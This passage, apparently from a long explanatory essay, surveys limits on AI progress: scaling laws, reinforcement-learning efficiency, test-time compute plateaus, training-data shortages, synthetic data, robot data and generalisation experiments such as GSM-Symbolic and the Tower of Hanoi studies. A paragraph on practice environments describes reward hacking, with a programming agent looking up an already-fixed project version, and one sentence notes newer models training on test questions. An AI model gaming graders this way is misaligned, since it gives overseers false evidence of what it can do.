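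Errors also compound over long tasks, as in Majumdar's calculation for long answers. If a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. The completion rate rises to 61% at 99% accuracy per step, and to 95% at 99.9% accuracy. Steady progress on each step can therefore look like years of failure followed by sudden success on the whole task.

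In "AI scaling myths", a post on their site AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the loss falls predictably, but argue that users care about new abilities, and that no comparable law describes when these appear. Larger models have kept gaining abilities so far, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. If models mainly learn tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

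The usual reply is that scores on actual tasks have also risen predictably. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues chose Chinchilla's size from measurements of loss, and it then did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Kim and colleagues' combined models, which had a lower loss, scored 9% higher on average on three simple question-answering tests than their best model with the usual settings. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that when a model improved on the kind of text it was trained on, it improved in step on other kinds, though it always did somewhat worse on them.

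This reply answers the claim that loss is irrelevant to users, but much of the original argument remains unanswered. An average score over hundreds of questions can rise smoothly even when nobody can predict which questions the next model will get right. The evidence is also better for short questions than for long jobs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models and more data often bring predictable gains in question answering, but that success on jobs with many steps also depends heavily on the harness. In one case it cites, researchers substantially improved a programming agent's results by redesigning its interface, without changing the model.

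Narayanan and Kapoor's post predates reasoning systems, and its claim concerns scaling alone. Later progress came increasingly from reinforcement learning and inference compute, so it neither confirms nor refutes that claim.

### Rare concepts

Progress may be especially hard on things that seldom appear in the training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) examined models that learn from images and text together, comparing how often each concept appeared in the training data with how well the models recognised it in tests. The relationship was log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in examples brought roughly the same gain in accuracy. If that gain were 10 percentage points, moving from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many examples.

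Models were much less accurate on concepts that never appeared in their training data than on common ones. This counts against the idea that training on many other things is enough for a model to recognise unfamiliar ones. A rare bird or an unusual disease could therefore stay difficult for a model long after it recognises cats and cars reliably.

The comparison is between different concepts, however, and common concepts may also be easier to recognise for other reasons. It therefore does not show what would happen if developers deliberately collected examples of one rare concept. Related material also seems able to replace some of the missing examples, though how much probably varies from task to task. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites work from 2025 on models that learn two languages, which found that good text in one language can partly make up for a shortage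 in the other.

### Reinforcement learning

The formulas so far describe pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power much less efficiently, because the model has to do a lot of computation to gain very little information.

In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. At the loss of 1.97 in the table above, each new token carries about 2.8 bits of information that the model did not already have. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole solution and then learns only whether it passed or failed. That result carries at most 1 bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, pretraining on the same amount of text would provide up to 28,000 bits. The gap widens as tasks get longer, so training on a week-long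 project would take an enormous amount of computing power.

The number of bits in a training signal is a poor measure of its usefulness, though. Most of the information in ordinary text concerns word choice, names and other details that matter little for any particular task, whereas the result of an attempt at a task concerns what the developers want to improve. Pretraining has also given the model much of the knowledge it needs, so reinforcement learning may only need to make the model use that knowledge more reliably.

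Developers can also get more information out of each attempt. Running 50 tests on a program, for example, can give 50 results instead of one. The Go and chess programs that learned by playing against themselves used extensive calculation to find good moves, trained a network on the resulting games, and then used the improved network to produce better games. On AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor call this spectacularly successful and think a similar approach may work for writing code. They expect such domains to be the exception, because tasks like translation, unlike games, are not completely self-contained.

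Ord's argument is strongest when a model fails every attempt, because a result that is certain in advance carries no information, so the model learns nothing from trying again. Developers then have to provide easier versions of the task, partial credit or human examples. That is feasible for many school mathematics problems, but much harder for an unsolved scientific problem that nobody knows how to divide into easier ones.

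### Letting the model work longer

Developers can also give a finished model more inference compute by letting it work longer on a single attempt, or by having it make several attempts and choose one. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested both methods with a benchmark they call General AgentBench. It combines search, programming, reasoning and tool use, and requires the agent to pick suitable tools from one large collection. They compared ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and studied longer runs in detail for five of them.

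In these longer runs, the software told an agent to continue whenever it tried to stop, until it had used a set number of tokens. Most agents improved at first, and then their scores levelled off or fell. Qwen3-235B's search scores improved significantly as the limit rose from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens, but not when it rose to 128,000. Agents often lost correct answers they had found in shorter runs. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the growing record of earlier work, which interferes with the agent's reasoning, and partly to chance, because every run started from the beginning. Scores still levelled off when the agent summarised its progress or GPT-5 checked its work, although the checking did raise them.

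Going from one attempt to four increased the share of tasks with at least one correct solution by roughly half. The models often failed to pick that solution, and in some cases their choices got worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 was generally even worse at judging other models' work than those models were themselves. The difference between producing a correct solution and recognising it is called the verification gap. For example, if each of four independent attempts has a 30% chance of being right, at least one will be right 76% of the time, but a system that picks at random will be right only 30% of the time.

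These plateaus are an obstacle, but they need not be permanent. A program that checks formal proofs can pick out the one correct proof among a thousand, so the verification gap can disappear on verifiable tasks. Li and colleagues also did not test methods that compress the record of earlier work, which could reduce the interference they observed, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Their results support only the conclusion that agents of that generation could not keep improving indefinitely with more time on tasks with no reliable check.

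*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why extra work can be wasted. In the 1,338 runs it covers, AI agents had ten hours to train another language model. The agents were good at fixing faults and adjusting settings, but they changed their overall strategy, such as the training method or the data source, in only 74 of 3,557 steps (2.1%) from one training experiment to the next.

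In further experiments, Lim and colleagues gave an agent advice from a second AI system. The agent followed all 22 suggestions for adjusting its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing strategy. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens it used. On much harder competition problems, some 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agent had used the extra tokens to refine its initial strategy.

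When a human told the agent partway through to switch to a particular strategy, its results improved on all three benchmarks, by up to 17 percentage points. When the researchers only asked it to reconsider, it kept its strategy. The agent could therefore carry out a better strategy but did not choose it. This counts against the idea that more inference compute will solve every problem, but it also suggests that training agents to change course may be the remedy. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model as the trainee and only a few runs per setting. They also chose the moment and the new strategy for each switch themselves. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for the experiments because newer models gave erratic results or trained on the test questions.

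### How far a curve can be extended

Any prediction from a scaling law extends a curve beyond the models that anyone has trained. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how uncertain this can be. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the usual formula, and looked for other versions of it that matched the same runs at least as well. They extended each version to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. Versions that fitted equally well gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

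Some of this disagreement arose because the usual fitting method had not found the best fit. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also constructed an example of two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, whose forecasts still differed by a factor of 75. A single cost forecast for a much larger model can therefore be far off even if the formula has the right form.

Scaling laws are most relevant to the claim that some tasks will always require too much data or computing power. Researchers can use them to see when a particular training method is starting to need very large amounts of either, and to estimate roughly how much more the next improvement in loss will take. Estimating what a task will take also requires knowing the loss it demands, and a loss value doesn't indicate whether a model has reached the level of a good surgeon or novelist. A better method can also change the amount of data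 or computing power needed, as it did for Kim and colleagues.

The formulas do not support the claim that a task is impossible for every machine. In the standard formula, improvement slows but never stops, and the only fixed limit is E. E limits how well text can be predicted and, if it really is the irreducible error, applies to people too.

A scaling curve does not guarantee that improvement will continue. On AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the clock speed of computer processors, which rose for years and then levelled off in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much for too little benefit. The earlier trend gave no sign that it was about to end.

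## Whether enough training data exists

The scaling formulas predict that error will keep falling as long as developers can find more text. But people have written a limited amount, and much of it is private or of little use for training. For some tasks, such as handling objects with a robot arm, hardly any suitable recordings exist.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people, starting with Google's search index of about 250 billion web pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Because all these numbers are uncertain, the researchers repeated the calculation many times with values from the plausible range of each. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100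 trillion.

As a check, they estimated how much internet users write each year and added up the totals. The result, about 3,100 trillion tokens, is an upper bound because it includes posts and messages that search engines cannot reach.

Epoch AI, the organisation behind the study, then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. It assumed that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, and that training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. It estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

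In 2024, the largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would grow past 300 trillion in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on computing power and concluded that a single training run would probably use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the finished model cheaper to run.

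According to Fortune (2024), the researchers first projected in 2022 that high-quality text would run out in 2026, then chose a later date after developers had learned to get more out of the same text. According to the site Data Stewards, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, still gives a projected range of 2026 to 2032.

Newer figures for computing power allow a rough update. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a training run using the full stock of data would take about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra, about a fiftieth as many. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, developers will use the full stock in about two and a half years,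 around 2029. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁷ operations correspond to about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the effective stock. GPT-6 Astra would have used fewer tokens if much of the computation went into reinforcement learning, and more if OpenAI trained a smaller model for longer.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has claimed that AI training has already exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. The estimates do not support this if he means all public text. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, makes the more plausible claim that AI companies have used up all the easily accessible data. Hundreds of trillions of tokens may remain, but lower-quality text such as forum chatter will not replace textbooks, however much of it there is.

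### How developers responded

Developers moved away from ever-larger pretraining runs well before the projected date. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Each main GPT version had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5, which was released that summer. A Stanford panel has since concluded that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The shift shows that bigger pretraining runs had become a poor investment, but a shortage of text is only one possible reason.

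Much of the effort to get more data has gone into creating it specifically for training. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies spend over $10 billion a year on such data, mostly on small datasets made by experts in fields such as programming and finance. Paying people to write ordinary text in bulk would make little sense. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

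Private text is another possible source. The same researchers estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Using it would also gravely violate privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the text.

### Repeating and filtering text

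The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again, which works well for about four passes. Experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite suggest that repetition can increase the effective amount of data by a factor of 3 to 15 at most, and the higher values require very inefficient training. Adding program code could also make up for losing up to 75% of the text.

Bryant and Liu saw the limit in a small experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Models improved with size up to about 250,000 parameters, and beyond that even their best results got worse. Their formula also helps a developer divide a budget between data and computation. As examples become more expensive, the best plan is to buy fewer and train on them more times. This is useful in fields like medical imaging, where an expert has to label each picture, but repeated training can't teach a model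 about a disease that appears in none of the pictures.

Filtering improves average text quality by removing duplicates, spam and other material that teaches the model little. Villalobos and colleagues describe one project in which carefully filtered web pages trained better models than collections assembled by hand. In another, keeping only 10% of the raw text gave the best results, and adding back the rest had no apparent benefit over repeating that 10%.

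The gains from choosing data well have been modest, though. In one study, discarding the worst text helped less than tripling the amount of data would have, and in another it helped about as much as having 20% more data. Filtering makes better use of scarce text, but it also reduces the amount available.

### Text written by models

A model can write exercises, explanations and worked solutions for another model to learn from, and it can do so in large volumes. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were trained partly on generated data. It also reports that the company Writer built a model almost entirely from generated data for $700,000, against an estimated $4.6 million for a similar model trained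 on real data. This saving does not prove that generated text can replace human text, because the models that write it usually learned from human text.

The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto demonstrated it in an experiment published in *Nature* by repeatedly training models on generated data, as the Korean newspaper 아시아경제 describes in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*. Within a few generations, the models had lost the pattern of the original data and wrote gibberish. Rare cases disappeared because the models treated them as errors.

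Rare cases can disappear from training data when models learn from other models' output. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. Even if the first model reproduces the frequency perfectly, the chance that none of its 1,000 documents mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, no later model can learn about the disease.

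In this example, collapse happens because generated text replaces the original. If the human documents stay in the training set, each new model can learn about the disease from them. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing human and generated text reduces the problem to some extent, as does making the generated text more varied. Developers can therefore largely guard against collapse by keeping their human data. This may become harder as machine-written pages fill the web, because developers will no longer be able to assume that people wrote the new text they collect.

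Even when training on generated text avoids collapse, that text can contain no more information about the world than the model that wrote it received, by the data processing inequality from the section on proofs. Rewriting can still help by making that information easier to learn. New information has to come from outside the model, for example from a program that checks each proof and discards the faulty ones. Generated data have worked best so far when combined with an outside source of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated data.

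Checking is much harder in the experimental sciences. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that mathematics consists mostly of text that a computer can verify, whereas testing a scientific claim often requires a real experiment. Published papers also leave out most of the failed attempts, troubleshooting and discussions with colleagues. A model cannot reliably invent these records, though laboratories could start to keep them. According to The Living Library, the AI Index 2026 concludes that generated data have not yet proved a full substitute for real data in general pretraining.

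### Practice with automatic checking

Reinforcement learning needs tasks for a model to practise on, rather than text to imitate. The model practises in an environment, which is software it can act in, such as a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores the attempt. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and the grader would compare the model's answer with the correct one.

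For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like the messaging service Slack costs around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks, which is a lot of practice but covers far less variety than trillions of words of text.

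A model learns nothing from a task if its attempts all fail or all succeed. Several of the people interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3% at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks as their models improve.

The most common concern in the interviews was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A programming agent might look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Even a solution written without such shortcuts can be poor, since a badly designed program can still pass the tests. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy but managing them and controlling quality was much harder.

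Practice environments get around the text shortage wherever a reliable grader exists, and companies are now extending them from mathematics and programming to office work. They can teach a model a task that nobody has described in writing. But someone has to build each kind of environment, and skills learned in one do not always carry over to other tasks. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, which are the easiest to make, transfer less well to other abilities.

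### How a model can surpass its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate people can surpass them. They trained small transformers on records of chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules.

The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. If the model gives move i the probability p_i, at temperature τ it plays that move with a probability proportional to p_i^(1/τ). At τ = 1, it plays each move as often as the players in its data did. As τ approaches zero, it always plays the most common move.

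Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. At a temperature of τ = 1, the model is right 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it is right 73% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right. Lowering the temperature favours the most common move, which is the right one here because the mistakes are split six ways. If the other 60% all made the same mistake, the model would make it almost every time at a low temperature. Averaging therefore helps only when people make different mistakes.

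A vote can also combine specialists. Suppose three doctors each know a different field perfectly and guess at random among ten diagnoses in the other two. For any patient, the doctors give the correct diagnosis an average probability of 40% and each wrong one less than 7%. A model that picks the most likely diagnosis would be right in all three fields, which none of the doctors could manage. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is essential in their setting, because a model that gives each answer as often as the experts do only matches their average score, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

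Their models' ratings came from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

| Highest-rated players in the training data | Model's rating near zero temperature | Better than its teachers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | no significant gain over 1500 | No |

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where weak players tend to blunder. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its teachers' moves were less varied. Players rated 1000 often play like 1500-rated players who make random errors, but 1500-rated players don't resemble 2000-rated players in the same way. Measurements of how much the players' choices differed in common positions fit this explanation, though three models is a small sample.

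The experiment shows that a model can outperform the people it imitates, but all the gains stopped at a rating of about 1500, far below a strong club player. Zhang and colleagues say it offers no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. On real tasks, experts often share blind spots because they had the same training and read the same books, and a vote among them would preserve those blind spots.

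Self-play, the method AlphaZero used, needs no human games and does not have this limit. The rules of chess determine who won just as reliably when both sides play better than any human ever has, so the system can keep learning from the results when it has no better human player to imitate. No such rules determine whether an essay or a treatment plan is good. The score has to come from people, from a model of their judgement or from waiting to see how the patient does, so the system may learn to score well without doing the job well.

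### How little language a child needs

People learn language from far less data than models do. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that a college-age person has encountered about 350 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is about 34,000 times as many.

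The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a child hears words while seeing, touching and doing the things they refer to, and can ask questions. A language model gets only the text. The child's brain also benefits from evolution. But none of this help consists of trillions of words, so at least one kind of learner can master language without them.

Researchers built BabyLM, a collection of text closer in size and kind to what people encounter, to study models under more human conditions. Its third version has 150 million tokens, less than half of what a college-age person has encountered. The 2026 study of verb phrases used it to train three models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues' combined models, trained on a similar amount of text, cut the need for text by a factor of about five, which is a large reduction for a change of training method but small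 compared with 34,000.

Gains in efficiency may still offset the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, roughly the rate at which training sets have been growing. Nobody knows how much of this improvement comes from better use of data. If most of it does, the stock of text could last much longer than the projections suggest.

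### Robots

Data are scarcest for robots that handle objects. Developers could collect text that people had already written on the web, but almost nobody has recorded how hard a hand grips a wet glass or how the fingers adjust when the glass slips.

In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the difference between language and robot training data as a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text that trains a large language model. Reading Llama 3's 12 trillion words of training text at 240 words a minute, without a break, would take 95,000 years. Robot developers cannot expect to match that quantity any time soon. We can't work out from this figure how much data a robot needs, because a year of reading and a year of robot experience are different kinds of data.

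The most accurate way to collect robot data is remote operation, in which a person steers the robot's arms while the robot records its camera images and every movement of its joints. But each hour of data takes an hour of someone's time. A thousand operators working 2,000 hours a year would record about 230 years of data annually, and would need more than four centuries to reach 100,000 years.

Simulation is much faster, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and score each attempt automatically. It works less well for objects that bend, slip or tear, since small errors in the simulated friction or stiffness can make a learned movement fail on a real object.

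Video is the most plentiful source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds video equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice their estimate for indexed text. A video of someone tying a shoelace shows how the hands move, but not the forces they apply or the commands a robot would need to do the same with a differently built hand.

Robots still perform poorly in unfamiliar surroundings, and they are far worse than almost any adult at household jobs. BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of the Stanford report, gives household robots a success rate of 12% in real situations, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks. Many RLBench tasks are short actions like opening a drawer, so part of the gap probably comes from the household jobs being harder rather than from the move out of simulation. The figures mostly describe 2025, and newer robots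 may do better.

Goldberg proposes starting with jobs that conventional engineering can already make reliable, such as sorting parcels, and having the robots collect data while doing paid work. Self-driving cars have gathered much of their data in a similar way. It is harder to get started with housework, because few people would pay for a robot that usually fails, and without customers a company has no homes to collect data in.

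## Experiments on generalisation to unfamiliar problems

Developers cannot record every situation a robot will meet in a stranger's kitchen, and the same is true of most other work. How far AI can go therefore depends on how well it handles problems unlike those it learned from. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks do this badly, and he concludes that language models will "never be reliable". Researchers test claims like this by altering problems that a model can solve and measuring how its score changes.

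### How the experiments work

Researchers usually test generalisation by changing one feature of a problem, such as the names in a story or the order of the facts, while keeping its difficulty the same. A model that solves the original problems with a general method should score about the same on the changed versions. A large drop suggests that it relied on something the change removed.

Such results are harder to interpret when a test is contaminated, meaning that its questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can work out 80 of 100 questions and remembers the answers to 10 more. It will score 90 on the originals and 80 on new versions. The drop shows that the first score was too high, but the model still solved 80 questions it had never seen, so it does more than memorise.

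Human scores can help detect contamination. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. People did better on the 2025 contest, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse. One likely reason is that some of the 2024 problems were in their training data.

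An unfair test makes a capable model look weak. The changed problem may be ambiguous, or harder in a way that nobody noticed. The required answer may be longer than the model can write, or the grading program may reject correct answers in an unexpected layout.

It is also hard to change only one thing in these experiments. Li and colleagues ran the General AgentBench tasks both with only the tools meant for each kind of task and with the full collection. With the full collection, GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 48.4 to 45.0. On a set of hard web searches, Claude's score rose from 16.2 to 23.1. They attribute gains like this to models finding uses for tools from other fields, so the larger collection distracted models on some tasks and helped them on others.

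### Reworded school mathematics

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that should not affect the answer.

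The researchers tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Google's Gemma2-9b-it) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the early reasoning system o1-preview).

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
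| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

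The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. Each model's original score rests on 100 questions, so a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Many of the drops in score were not much larger than that. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as an example of research that lacks statistical care. They defend their significance test but accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

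Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the experiment with 20 of the models. They allowed for some templates being harder than others and found a significant change in only eight models. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, so the difficulty had changed. Taking this into account removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under all four alternative prompts they tried, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written calculation.

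The irrelevant remarks caused much larger falls, which chance cannot explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, suggests another explanation, that many such remarks are ambiguous. A reader might reasonably think the small kiwis were mentioned because they should not count like the rest. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not publish this part of their data, so the post uses a new set of 945 problems with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. When tested on it in March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed falls similar to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then judged which remarks were truly irrelevant. On the 117 problems that passed, the three models lost at most 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

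This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original fall, but the filter used a language model to identify clearly irrelevant remarks, and it may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the falls were still indistinguishable from zero.

Neither experiment shows how people would do. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names, but they give no scores from schoolchildren. If many children also subtract the small kiwis, the mistake is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines.

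### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues, some of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, used puzzles whose size they could control instead of public test questions. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The rules and the method for solving the puzzle are the same for any number of disks.

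The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river with limits on who could be left together. The researchers compared reasoning systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions of the same models that answer without long reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

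On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning versions began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these systems had not learned to solve planning problems in a general way.

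*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, identified a clear error in the river puzzle test. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models received a zero for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a written solution for roughly 12 disks. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

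The length limit cannot be the whole explanation, because most models failed before reaching nine disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early by choice. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a test in which the 30,000-token limit did not cut off any answers. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still failed at about seven or eight disks.

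Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could have worked it out themselves, because programming courses have used this exercise for decades.

Compounding errors, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task, could cause much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish the 7-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, 28% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle 0.003% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the figures are 88% and 36%.

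Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, although that version can be solved in only 11 crossings. Solution length therefore does not explain the failure, and longer solutions are not always harder to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives each move, while the river puzzle requires searching through states where most choices break a rule. The river puzzle is also less common in books and on websites, so the models had probably seen fewer solutions to it.

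*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also re-examined both puzzles and criticised the use of unsolvable cases. These replies do not show that the models could carry out the procedure reliably however large the puzzle. They do undermine the broader claim that the models could not reason, because some of the zero scores came from unsolvable problems and others from having to write out a long list of moves. The experiment had no human baseline, and few people could write down 1,023 correct moves from memory. People would normally use a pencil or a set of disks, and a model with access to a computer can write and run a program.

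### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Reasoning systems get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, so it matters whether this training teaches them to solve new kinds of problem or only makes existing abilities more reliable. Researchers examine this with a measure called pass@k. They let a model try each problem k times, and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then

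pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

A user who asks each question once would much prefer the trained model, but the untrained one can sometimes solve both problems.

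In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Most of the models had between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

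A model given hundreds of attempts could reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems, the untrained model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely because the answer has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

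By contrast, a small model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat the same model without that training at every number of attempts. The network's size was therefore not the limit.

Shojaee and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. On an older mathematics test, reasoning and ordinary versions of the same models reached similar pass@k scores with the same total number of tokens. On AIME and on medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions still did better.

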